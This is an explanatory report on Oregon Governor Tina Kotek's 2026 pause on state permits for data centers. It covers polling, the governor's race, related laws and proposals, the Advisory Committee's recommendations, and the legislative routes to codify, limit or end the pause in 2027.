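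The steady results suggest that public opinion is fairly settled and doesn't depend much on whether pollsters call the policy a "halt" or a "ban." But all of these surveys came before the permit pause, so none measured reaction to Kotek's letter. Respondents could support a halt and still dislike a governor ordering one without a legislative vote. The statewide totals also don't show what people think in Umatilla or Boardman, where a halt would cost the most.

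DHM Research found that large majorities of Democrats, Republicans and unaffiliated voters supported the restrictive policies in the July survey. Yet voters tended to think only their own party agreed with them. This may help explain why both candidates for governor moved in the same direction.

### Data centers in the governor's race

Kotek's Republican opponent, state Senator Christine Drazan, did not initially support a moratorium. In August she supported communities that turned data centers away but opposed an "arbitrary moratorium," Nanguneri reported. She focused instead on taxes, accusing Kotek of backing "tax giveaways" to data centers for more than a decade.

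The accusation referred to a 2012 vote. As a state representative, Kotek had supported a bill on enterprise zones, where companies can avoid property taxes for years in return for investment and jobs. The bill ensured that a data center company in a zone would owe tax only on its physical assets, not on the value of its brand or network.

Both candidates had mixed records on data centers. Drazan attacked the tax breaks but said she wouldn't retreat from them if elected. She had also voted against the POWER Act, the 2025 law on data centers' electricity rates, and Kotek's campaign criticized that vote. Kotek had supported a 2026 economic package that would have expanded access to enterprise zones, but after a backlash she backed an amended bill that temporarily kept new data centers out of one of the zone programs. In August, she still said Oregon should have more data centers "over time."

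In early September, Kotek and Drazan endorsed a moratorium within hours of each other, according to OPB's *Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor’s race* (2026). After that, they mostly argued about who should have acted sooner. John Horvick, a senior vice president at DHM Research, had told Nanguneri that blaming an opponent for data centers was "basic blocking and tackling."

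The race was close when Kotek wrote to DEQ. Drazan led 47% to 46% in OPB's September poll. On October 8, the day before the letter, OPB's *2 new polls suggest Kotek may lead in Oregon governor’s race* (2026) reported the first public polls showing Kotek ahead.

Kotek didn't announce the letter, which suggests it may not have been a campaign move, even though it gave her an answer to Drazan's attacks on an issue where most voters wanted restrictions. She may have planned to bring it up at the final debate on October 13, or she may have wanted to avoid a fight with Amazon and the eastern counties before the election. Her office doesn't seem to have explained why she didn't announce it. Voters learned of the letter three weeks before election day because of Oregon Rural Action.

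### The result, and what Kotek has said since

The Associated Press declared Kotek the winner early on November 4. She led Drazan 51.8% to 45.5% in early returns (VanderHart and Dake, 2026, *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek projected to win re-election*). By November 6, with most votes counted, her lead had grown to more than 8 percentage points, which would be the strongest result for an Oregon governor in decades if it held, according to OPB's *‘I’m back to work’* (2026). Drazan hadn't formally conceded by then.

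The permit pause probably didn't decide the race. Kotek was already ahead in two polls before she sent the letter, and her campaign had relied on tying the election to discontent with Republicans in Washington, as Nanguneri (2026) reported in *Tina Kotek declares victory in Oregon governor’s race*. In OPB's September poll, voters' main worries included rising costs, high taxes and homelessness.

Kotek told reporters on November 6 that voters had chosen the candidate closer to their "values and vision." That may be true in general, but it isn't a mandate for the permit pause, because voters who opposed any moratorium had no major candidate to choose.

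Kotek doesn't seem to have said since the election whether she will keep the pause until July 1, extend it or lift it early. Her clearest statement was that she wants lawmakers to pass "a bill around data center oversight and standards in the first 60 days" of the session, which opens on January 19. That deadline would fall around March 19, more than three months before the pause is due to end.

She also told reporters she wouldn't "stand back and wait for the Legislature to figure it out." She was speaking about the session in general, but the remark suggests she will push for a data center bill herself.

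If Drazan had won, she could have withdrawn Kotek's letter after taking office in January. She might have kept it, given her support for a moratorium, but opponents of the pause would have had a new governor to lobby. Now they have to change Kotek's mind, win in court or persuade the Legislature to intervene.

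## What have Oregon legislators done about the pause so far?

As of early December 2026, Oregon legislators do not seem to have passed a law, held a committee vote or filed a bill to codify, limit or reverse the permit pause. The Legislature's last regular session ended in March, seven months before Kotek wrote to DEQ, and the next opens on January 19, 2027. Legislators have since held hearings and drafted bills, but they can't pass a law until they are back in session, so a court would have trouble treating their inaction as consent to the pause.

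Oregon already had two recent laws on data centers when Kotek ordered the pause, but neither halts construction. One concerns electricity rates and the other mainly concerns business tax breaks.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| POWER Act (2025) | Law | Puts data centers in their own electricity rate class |
| House Bill 4084 (2026) | Law | Temporarily bars new data centers from enterprise-zone tax breaks |
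| Three-year moratorium | Announced in August | Would halt new large data centers |
| Kotek's own bill | Promised, details not released | Would set requirements for water, energy and transparency |
| Advisory Committee's recommendations | Sent to Kotek on December 2 | Would halve tax breaks and phase out diesel generators, among other changes |

### The two laws

The POWER Act deals with who pays for the electricity data centers use. The Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee spent part of a June meeting on how well the act protects household rates (*Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5*, 2026). The act doesn't replace DEQ's permits, so a company can pay the higher rate and still be unable to build.

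House Bill 4084 began as an attempt to attract investment. In December 2025, the week she announced her reelection bid, Kotek promised policies to make Oregon one of the more business-friendly states. The bill was her main proposal for the 2026 session, according to *Data centers are cut — for now — from a bill* (VanderHart, 2026). It would let local governments exempt new investments in enterprise zones from property tax for up to 10 years in some cases, instead of the usual five.

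The bill also set out a fast track for state permits. To qualify, a project had to belong to one of Oregon's targeted industries and cost at least $100 million in the Portland area or $25 million in rural areas. Data centers easily meet the cost thresholds, but it is unclear whether they count as a targeted industry. Seven months later, Kotek told DEQ to stop issuing data center permits.

Data centers quickly became the bill's main problem. Because they are so expensive to build, they already received most of the value of enterprise-zone tax breaks, according to the state's economic development agency. Their tax savings from standard enterprise zones had grown from about $45 million to $85 million in one year.

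Senator Jeff Golden, an Ashland Democrat, co-chaired the budget subcommittee that was due to hear the bill. He planned an amendment to bar data centers and cryptocurrency mines from the tax breaks. The bill then disappeared from the agenda, and Golden told a hearing that this happened after he made his plan clear. He said he had taken the matter "all the way to the top of the food chain."

The bill reappeared in the Joint Subcommittee on Capital Construction, which handles bills that still need work late in a session. There, Representative Nancy Nathanson, a Eugene Democrat, proposed temporarily excluding new data centers. According to the Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026), she mainly wanted to give the Advisory Committee time to make recommendations before the 2027 session. That committee had met only once by then. "It really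 is a short pause," Nathanson told her colleagues, who approved the change on March 2.

Kotek had said the week before that she wouldn't support safeguards against data centers in the bill. On the day of the vote, her office backed Nathanson's amendment, saying it would "address immediate concerns" and leave time to develop further policies. She used a similar argument for the permit pause in October.

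Some rural Republicans opposed the exclusion. Senator Mike McLane of Powell Butte said data centers had brought hundreds of long-term jobs to Crook County and stabilized its economy. He wanted local governments to decide which projects deserve tax breaks, and complained that disputes in the Willamette Valley, where most Oregonians live, keep affecting people east of the mountains. Morrow County officials later made a similar argument about private land.

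The exclusion took effect on June 5, 2026, according to *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Data centers that already receive the tax breaks keep them, as do approved projects that were still being planned or built.

The Portland Tribune described Nathanson's amendment as blocking only the extra years of benefits, while VanderHart and DWT describe a bar on all enterprise-zone breaks. DWT's description is probably more accurate because DWT was writing about the enacted law.

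Even on that reading, the exclusion may affect only a small part of the tax breaks. The advocacy group Tax Fairness Oregon estimated that data centers receive $457 million a year from all the state's tax breaks, and the $85 million from standard enterprise zones was less than a fifth of that. New projects can still apply to the Strategic Investment Program, a separate property tax incentive. Some rural areas also offer longer enterprise-zone breaks, and DWT doesn't specify whether the exclusion covers those.

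The exclusion ends 90 days after the 2027 session adjourns. The 2025 session ended on June 27, according to Stateside's *2025 State Legislative Session Takeaways*. If the 2027 session ended on the same date, the exclusion would last until September 25, almost three months longer than the permit pause. A company that got its air permit in July might have to choose between building without an enterprise-zone tax break and waiting until fall.

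House Bill 4084 shows that the Legislature was willing to pause a subsidy for data centers, but it is much weaker evidence that legislators would have stopped construction, since Golden couldn't even get his permanent ban on the tax breaks into the bill. By August he was proposing a moratorium, and he told Baumhardt that month that the ban "was a mild proposal that was treated as radical six months ago."

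### The three-year moratorium

Golden is working on that proposal with Senator Courtney Neron Misslin of Wilsonville and Representatives Lesly Muñoz of Woodburn and Farrah Chaichi of Beaverton, all Democrats. They plan to introduce it in the 2027 session. News From The States calls it the Responsible Data Center Development Act and lists Food & Water Watch, Columbia Riverkeeper and Oregon Rural Action among its supporters. The Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America and some farm owners also back it, according to Baumhardt.

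The proposal became public through Tammy Carpenter, then a Democratic candidate for a Beaverton House seat. She won in November and will be able to vote on it. She is also one of the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over data center tax breaks in Washington County, which includes Hillsboro.

Baumhardt describes the proposed moratorium as a pause on new, large data centers but gives no size threshold or exemptions. If the threshold is high, the moratorium could leave out mid-sized projects that Kotek's pause now stops. The sponsors would also have to decide whether the moratorium applies to land-use approvals, pollution permits or construction.

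The word "new" could matter even more, because if it limited the bill to new sites, Amazon could resume expanding its existing campuses once Kotek's pause ended, even during a three-year moratorium.

Kotek has not endorsed this version. At the September rally, she said she supported a moratorium but did not back the length and breadth the organizers wanted, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026). Protesters also shouted for her to declare a state of emergency, which she has not done.

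The proposal "appears to have little traction," according to *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers*, an unsigned article published by The Portland Focal on November 29, 2026. Even some data center skeptics worry privately that a three-year pause, or very strict rules, would push companies to states that let them run on coal and natural gas. Oregon would then have no say in how those companies operate, and the climate could be worse off.

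That concern is more serious for a three-year moratorium than for Kotek's pause. A company can plan around a delay of less than nine months, especially if its draft permit wasn't ready anyway. A moratorium starting in July 2027 would last until July 2030, and a company that needs computing capacity before then would have a strong reason to build elsewhere.

Carpenter argues that Oregon needs the three years to work out how to manage the industry's effects, and that thousands of residents are asking for the halt. The polls support her on public opinion, since about two-thirds of voters favored a temporary halt. But those polls didn't measure support for a three-year halt, and legislators who want stricter rules don't necessarily want to stop construction while they write them.

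### Kotek's promised bill and the other drafts

Kotek called for a statewide moratorium in September. But she has since said her own bill would set requirements for water use, transparency, energy use and sources of electricity, according to The Portland Focal. The bill seems to set conditions for building data centers. She could still add a moratorium, or let the permit pause expire once the new standards are law.

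Legislators met online with Governor Kotek's office in November to discuss data center legislation, but her policy staff gave no specifics about the bill. By the end of the month, Kotek hadn't taken a position on any of the legislators' own plans.

More than a dozen legislators, mostly Democrats, have drafted or supported such plans. Representative Willy Chotzen, a Portland Democrat, is coordinating the proposals in the House. He told The Portland Focal that the public is unhappy with the status quo and wants "bold action" (*Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate*, 2026).

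Legislators seem to agree most about taxes. Most of those involved want to end the tax breaks for data centers, and some want new taxes on equipment purchases or on the energy and water that data centers use. Representative Lamar Wise, another Portland Democrat, said the state needs to "tax the crap out of data centers." These taxes wouldn't stop DEQ from issuing permits, but they could make some projects unprofitable.

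Other drafts would make companies disclose how much power and water they use and end nondisclosure agreements for projects in the planning stage. The industry resisted disclosure for years but has now signaled it can accept it. One idea is to expand an existing program that charges data centers fees to pay for home efficiency and rooftop solar.

The drafts on backup power are the most relevant to the permit pause. Some would require data centers to use long-duration batteries instead of diesel generators, in which case a new site might not need an air permit. That would cut pollution, but it would also take away DEQ's main means of delaying construction, so another pause like the one in 2026 would be much less effective.

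The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, is preparing to fight restrictive bills. In the fall, it ran advertisements about the industry's economic contribution and commitment to energy efficiency.

Legislators had begun gathering information before the pause. On September 8, the day of the rally, the House Interim Committee on Climate, Energy, and Environment heard from state environmental regulators and the industry. Its chair, Milwaukie Democrat Mark Gamba, told the packed meeting that it was for "information gathering," not for going into "political mode," according to Sierra.

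Sheena Sharma, the Amazon manager, only partly answered Gamba's question about AI. She said the company had been in eastern Oregon since before the latest AI boom, but she wouldn't say how many of its Oregon data centers were dedicated to generative AI. That would make it hard to write a moratorium on AI data centers alone, which one of the July polls asked voters about, because legislators would need to know what each building is for. Companies can also change how they use their servers.

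Some legislators expect a bill to take much longer than the 60 days Kotek wants. They still have to reconcile their own plans with hers and with the Advisory Committee's recommendations.

### The Advisory Committee's final recommendations

The committee issued its final report on December 2, and co-chair Margaret Hoffman presented it to legislators the next day. The report's recommendations are not binding. At the committee's first meeting, co-chair Michael Jung said Kotek would decide when and how to involve agencies and the Legislature, according to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *DCAC Session 1 Facilitator Summary* (2026).

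A moratorium isn't among the recommendations that news outlets have listed. Newsberg (2026) reported that members avoided the word "moratorium" in August and talked about transparency and partnership between the state and local governments. Hoffman said in December that the state should send companies "a clear market signal" about the standards they must meet to build in Oregon, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). The committee seems to prefer growth under stricter conditions to a long halt.

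**Diesel generators.** The committee wants data centers to use renewable diesel in their backup generators by 2028 and to phase out all diesel generators by 2029, according to The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy, Farmland Loss* (2026). If the Legislature adopted these deadlines, a company that received its air permit in July 2027 might have to replace its new generators about two years later. Some companies might redesign their projects around batteries before the pause ends.

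Unlike Kotek's pause, the phase-out would also reduce pollution from generators already in place. Replacing all of the nearly 2,500 large ones by 2029 would be a huge job, and the industry will probably argue that it isn't feasible.

**Electricity.** New data centers would have to run entirely on clean energy, and existing ones would have four years to switch. Large data centers would help pay for grid upgrades and use less power when regional demand spikes. Data centers now use about a quarter of Oregon's electricity, and ECOnorthwest expects their share to exceed a third by 2030. Hoffman told legislators she couldn't "overstate the energy footprint" of potential development.

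**Location.** The committee proposed keeping data centers off the two most valuable classes of farmland and creating a 1,500-foot zone around homes and schools. The Portland Focal called this a "review zone" on December 2 and a required buffer two days later. A review zone might only mean closer scrutiny of sites that a buffer would rule out.

**Secrecy.** Public bodies could no longer sign nondisclosure agreements that hide a project's effects on public resources. Companies would have to report their water use every month and name their ultimate parent company in permit applications, land-use filings and requests for tax breaks, according to McNamara. A new industry-funded state office would oversee data centers, and a public dashboard would show information about them, which could help outsiders check claims like Umatilla's estimate of what the pause will cost.

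The committee recommends cutting tax breaks for future data centers by 50% and charging a fee to support schools. Data centers paid $60.2 million in property taxes in the most recent year on record and avoided about $450 million, according to an Oregonian analysis cited by The Portland Focal. The breaks therefore saved the companies almost 90% of what they would otherwise have owed.

How much the change would cost a company depends on details that the reports describe differently. McNamara writes that the committee would halve the incentives and also limit how long they last. The Portland Focal's December 4 article describes halving the number of years. Suppose a data center would owe $10 million a year without any tax break, and that its current break covers the full amount:

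- If the state halved the break each year, the company would pay $5 million in tax. The school fee would add $3 million if it were 30% of the full tax bill, as McNamara describes it, or $1.5 million if it were 30% of the tax waived, as The Portland Focal does.
- If the state halved the number of years instead, the company would pay only the $3 million school fee while the break lasted, and the full $10 million a year afterward.

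The committee would also end tax breaks for replacement computers. This could be costly for companies, because servers become obsolete within a few years and a data center may replace them several times during a long exemption.

Sam Diaz, executive director of 1000 Friends of Oregon, urged legislators to end the tax breaks completely. Many legislators seem to want the same thing, so the committee's 50% cut could become the industry's fallback position. The committee would keep some breaks so that local governments have something to offer companies when negotiating community benefits. That matters most in central and eastern Oregon, where Hoffman said the jobs and tax revenue from data centers are concentrated.

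## What would it take to codify, limit or end the pause in 2027?

Democrats have enough votes to write the permit pause into law in 2027 on their own, as long as a few Republicans attend. Ending it against Kotek's wishes would be much harder because it would take two-thirds of each chamber. Timing is the main problem for anyone who wants the pause to continue, since an ordinary law would take effect almost three months after the pause ends.

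### The votes

Democrats gained one Senate seat and two House seats in November, according to Willamette Week's *Democrats Bolster Supermajorities in Oregon Statehouse* (2026). They will hold the Senate 19–11 and the House 39–21, one seat short of two-thirds in each chamber. Ballotpedia's *Article IV, Oregon Constitution* gives the thresholds for passing bills, forming a quorum and extending a session.

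| Step | Senate (30 seats) | House (60 seats) | Do Democrats have the numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary bill, with or without an emergency clause | 16 | 31 | Yes |
| Pass a bill that raises revenue | 18 | 36 | Yes |
| Confirm a member of the Environmental Quality Commission | 16 | No vote | Yes |
| Form a quorum | 20 present | 40 present | No |
| Override a veto, if everyone attends | 20 | 40 | No |
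| Extend the session by five days | 20 | 40 | No |

Republicans can block any bill by staying away, because neither chamber has a quorum unless at least one Republican attends. Since 2022, legislators who miss ten floor sessions without permission can't serve another term. Senator Suzanne Weber couldn't run for reelection in 2026 because she took part in a 2023 walkout. A shorter walkout in the last days of a session could still kill a bill without disqualifying anyone from another term. Republicans might not want to walk out over data centers, though, since many of their voters favor restrictions.

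They can also slow bills down. Clerks must read each bill aloud, section by section, before the final vote unless two-thirds of the chamber waives the reading. A one-page moratorium would get through much faster than a long package of data center rules.

Under the Oregon State Legislature's *Constitution of Oregon* (2019), Kotek can veto a whole bill, single items in a spending bill, or only a bill's emergency clause, which lets a law take effect at once. If legislators passed exemptions to the pause, for example, she could accept them but strike the emergency clause, delaying them until the pause was over.

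Party leaders will largely decide whether a bill gets a vote. House Democrats have nominated Ben Bowman of Tigard as speaker, a job with broad power over which bills survive, according to OPB's *Julie Fahey is out as Oregon House speaker* (2026). Rob Wagner is the Democrats' choice to remain Senate president. Courtney Neron Misslin, a sponsor of the proposed three-year moratorium, is now an assistant majority leader (Oregon Senate Democrats, 2026). Still, a large majority doesn't guarantee that a bill will pass. In 2025, Democratic leaders unveiled a major transportation package with only weeks left in the session and couldn't find enough votes for it.

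Legislators also control DEQ's budget, and the next two-year budget starts on July 1, 2027, the day the pause ends. They could pay for more permit staff or attach a budget note, which is an instruction that an agency usually follows but that isn't law. A note telling DEQ to keep holding permits would therefore add little legal support to Kotek's letter. It might be more useful to tell DEQ to publish a list of the applications it has stopped.

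The Senate's power to confirm commission members is even less direct. Senators could ask nominees whether the commission should take over the pause and reject those whose answers they disliked, but they couldn't order the commission to act.

### The gap after July 1

A law normally takes effect 90 days after the session ends, no matter how early legislators passed it. For example, the 2026 session ended on March 6, according to the Oregon State Legislature, and House Bill 4084, the law with the enterprise-zone exclusion, took effect on June 5, the 91st day.

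The 2027 session can last at most 160 days. Counting January 19 as the first day, the last would be June 27.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 11 | Legislators choose leaders and can introduce bills, but can't pass them |
| January 19 | The regular session opens |
| About March 19 | Kotek's 60-day target for a data center bill |
| April 1 | Latest the session could end for an ordinary law to take effect by July 1 |
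| June 27 | The session reaches its 160-day limit |
| July 1 | The permit pause ends |
| September 26 | An ordinary law takes effect, if the session ended on June 27 |

This would leave an 87-day gap between the pause and the law. Meeting Kotek's 60-day target wouldn't close it, because the 90 days would still run from the end of the session. The session is also unlikely to end early. The 2025 session ran from January 21 to June 27, using 158 of its 160 days. Each five-day extension would lengthen the gap.

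The gap could matter a lot to companies whose draft permits are ready, because DEQ could publish those drafts in July, take comments and issue some of the permits before the new law took effect. A company at an earlier stage would probably still be waiting in September.

An emergency clause would solve the problem and requires no extra votes. A proposed constitutional amendment would have required a two-thirds vote of the Legislature for most emergency clauses, but it never reached voters, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Emergency Clause Vote Initiative (2018)*. If it had passed, Democrats would now be one vote short of that threshold in each chamber.

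The clause would also protect a moratorium from a referendum. Opponents can force a public vote only on laws that wait the full 90 days. If they gather signatures equal to 4% of the votes cast in the last regular election for governor, the law stays on hold until the vote, which would normally be in November 2028. Without the clause, data center companies could delay a moratorium by more than a year even if they expected to lose the vote. Voters recently rejected one of Kotek's priorities, a transportation funding law passed in a special session.

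For the bill to take effect immediately, legislators would have to keep tax changes out of it, because Oregon's constitution doesn't allow an emergency clause in tax legislation (Oregon Attorney General, 1972). A single bill that halted permits and cut data centers' tax breaks probably couldn't take effect until September. Legislators could avoid this delay for the permit halt by passing two bills, with an emergency clause only in the one on permits.

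House Bill 4084 avoided a similar gap because its enterprise-zone exclusion lasts until 90 days after the 2027 session. If Kotek had chosen the same end date for the permit pause, an ordinary law could have replaced it without a break.

### Codifying the pause

A law codifying the pause would need to direct DEQ to hold the permits despite any existing law or rule that requires a decision. It would also need to settle several questions that Kotek's letter seems to leave open.

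The first is what counts as a data center. Hospitals, universities and banks all run servers, and a broad definition could stop a hospital from replacing its backup generators. The law could cover only buildings used mainly for computing, or only companies that sell computing to others.

Legislators would probably also want a size threshold. New York's is 50 megawatts of electricity demand. The large generators at Oregon's data centers average about 2.4 megawatts each, so a 50-megawatt site would need roughly 21 of them to back up its full load. The average Oregon campus has about 64. A 50-megawatt threshold would cover most large projects if the law counted the whole campus. If it counted each building separately, a company could stay below the threshold by building in small phases.

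Legislators will find it harder to agree on how to treat pending applications. The law could stop every application DEQ hasn't decided, or exempt those that had reached public comment by a certain date. That exemption would help Amazon's Boardman project if the cutoff fell after September 2026. The law should also specify whether DEQ keeps preparing draft permits, and whether a city can renew a wastewater permit when it isn't adding a data center.

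A fixed end date, like the one in the three-year proposal that Baumhardt described, would help companies plan. Legislators who wanted a shorter pause could have it expire 90 days after a later session, which would give them time to replace it.

Codifying the pause would probably end most of the lawsuit by the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County. A new law would override the DEQ rules that the petitioners rely on, and a judge can't order an agency to do what a valid law forbids. If the judge had already ordered DEQ to resume permitting, the law would override that order for future decisions. Permits issued in the meantime would probably stand unless the law dealt with them.

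The petitioners could still ask for a ruling on the months before the law took effect. They might cite the law as evidence that Kotek lacked the power to act alone. Legislators could weaken that argument by stating in the law that they take no position on whether her letter was valid.

### Limiting the pause

Exemptions are the simplest way to narrow the pause. Legislators could exempt projects whose generators have good pollution controls, which would reward companies for polluting less. They could also exempt expansions of existing campuses, but that might let much of the industry's growth in Oregon continue. Supporters of the pause would lose very little by exempting routine renewals of city wastewater permits, and doing so would remove one of the parts of Kotek's letter that are hardest to defend.

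The other option is a deadline for DEQ's decisions. When the period starts matters more than how many days it lasts. Unlike the existing 45-day limit for land-discharge permits, a new limit could start when DEQ has a complete application, so DEQ couldn't delay the deadline by holding back a draft.

The law would also have to specify what happens when DEQ misses the deadline. Automatic approval would be the strongest penalty, but it would be risky for permits that DEQ issues under federal law, and residents could lose their chance to object. Legislators could instead let applicants go straight to court or get their fees back. Because DEQ is already slow to issue permits, a short deadline without money for staff could lead to more refusals or weaker reviews.

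These changes would narrow the lawsuit but might not end it. DEQ would have to resume work on the exempt projects, and the judge could concentrate on the rest. If the law set a deadline, Umatilla would have an easier case for any application the deadline covered, because a missed date is much easier to prove than an unreasonable delay. But if the law confirmed the pause for all other projects, Umatilla would probably lose its claim about those.

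Kotek might accept some limits on the pause as part of her own data center bill. Without her agreement, they would face the same veto as a full reversal.

### Reversing the pause

To end the pause, a law would have to order DEQ to resume processing the applications by a set date. Opponents would probably also want to stop Kotek from sending another letter. The law could bar categorical suspensions, meaning refusals to decide a whole class of applications because of the applicants' industry.

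A bar on suspending permits would need careful wording, because DEQ has to be able to decide which applications to work on first and may need to stop a group of permits when new evidence shows that a shared standard is unsafe. Legislators could allow suspensions only when a statute or a properly adopted commission rule authorizes them. They could also require a hearing, written findings and a time limit, much as Oregon already does for local moratoriums. The bar would have to cover orders from the governor as well as DEQ's own decisions.

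The party balance makes this outcome unlikely. Even if every Republican supported the bill, passing it would require votes from five Democratic senators and 10 Democratic representatives. Overriding a veto with every member present would require nine Democratic senators and 19 Democratic representatives.

The Legislature can get around the governor's veto by referring a bill to voters, which takes only ordinary majorities. But the vote would normally be held in November 2028, long after the pause ends, unless legislators ordered an earlier election. The polls also suggest that voters would be more likely to keep a temporary halt than to end it.

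A reversal that took effect before July would give Umatilla most of what it asked for, and the judge would probably dismiss the case as moot. A reversal that took effect in September would be too late to help with the current pause but could prevent another.

### Kotek's own options

Kotek can let the pause lapse by doing nothing. DEQ would then start publishing finished drafts in July, under whatever standards were in force. This would suit her if the Legislature had passed her bill with an emergency clause. If the bill didn't take effect until September, some companies could get permits under the old rules first.

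Kotek could also lift the pause early with another letter, perhaps as part of a deal with legislators or after a setback in court. The judge might then dismiss Umatilla's case, although the petitioners could argue that she was free to reinstate the pause.

Renewing the pause would close the gap but carry more legal risk. Extending it to September 26 would bring the total to 352 days, making it harder to defend as a short delay. Kotek would have a stronger justification than she had in October if the Legislature had already passed a law and she was only holding permits until it took effect. If legislators had debated a moratorium and rejected it, a second letter would look much more like an attempt to make law without them.

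The Environmental Quality Commission could cover the gap more safely with a temporary rule, which can last 180 days, more than twice as long as needed. The commission would still have to show that waiting would cause serious harm, but a rush of permits just before stricter standards took effect would be stronger evidence than a general wish for more time.

Kotek could also extend the state-land pause, which ends the same day, with much less legal risk.
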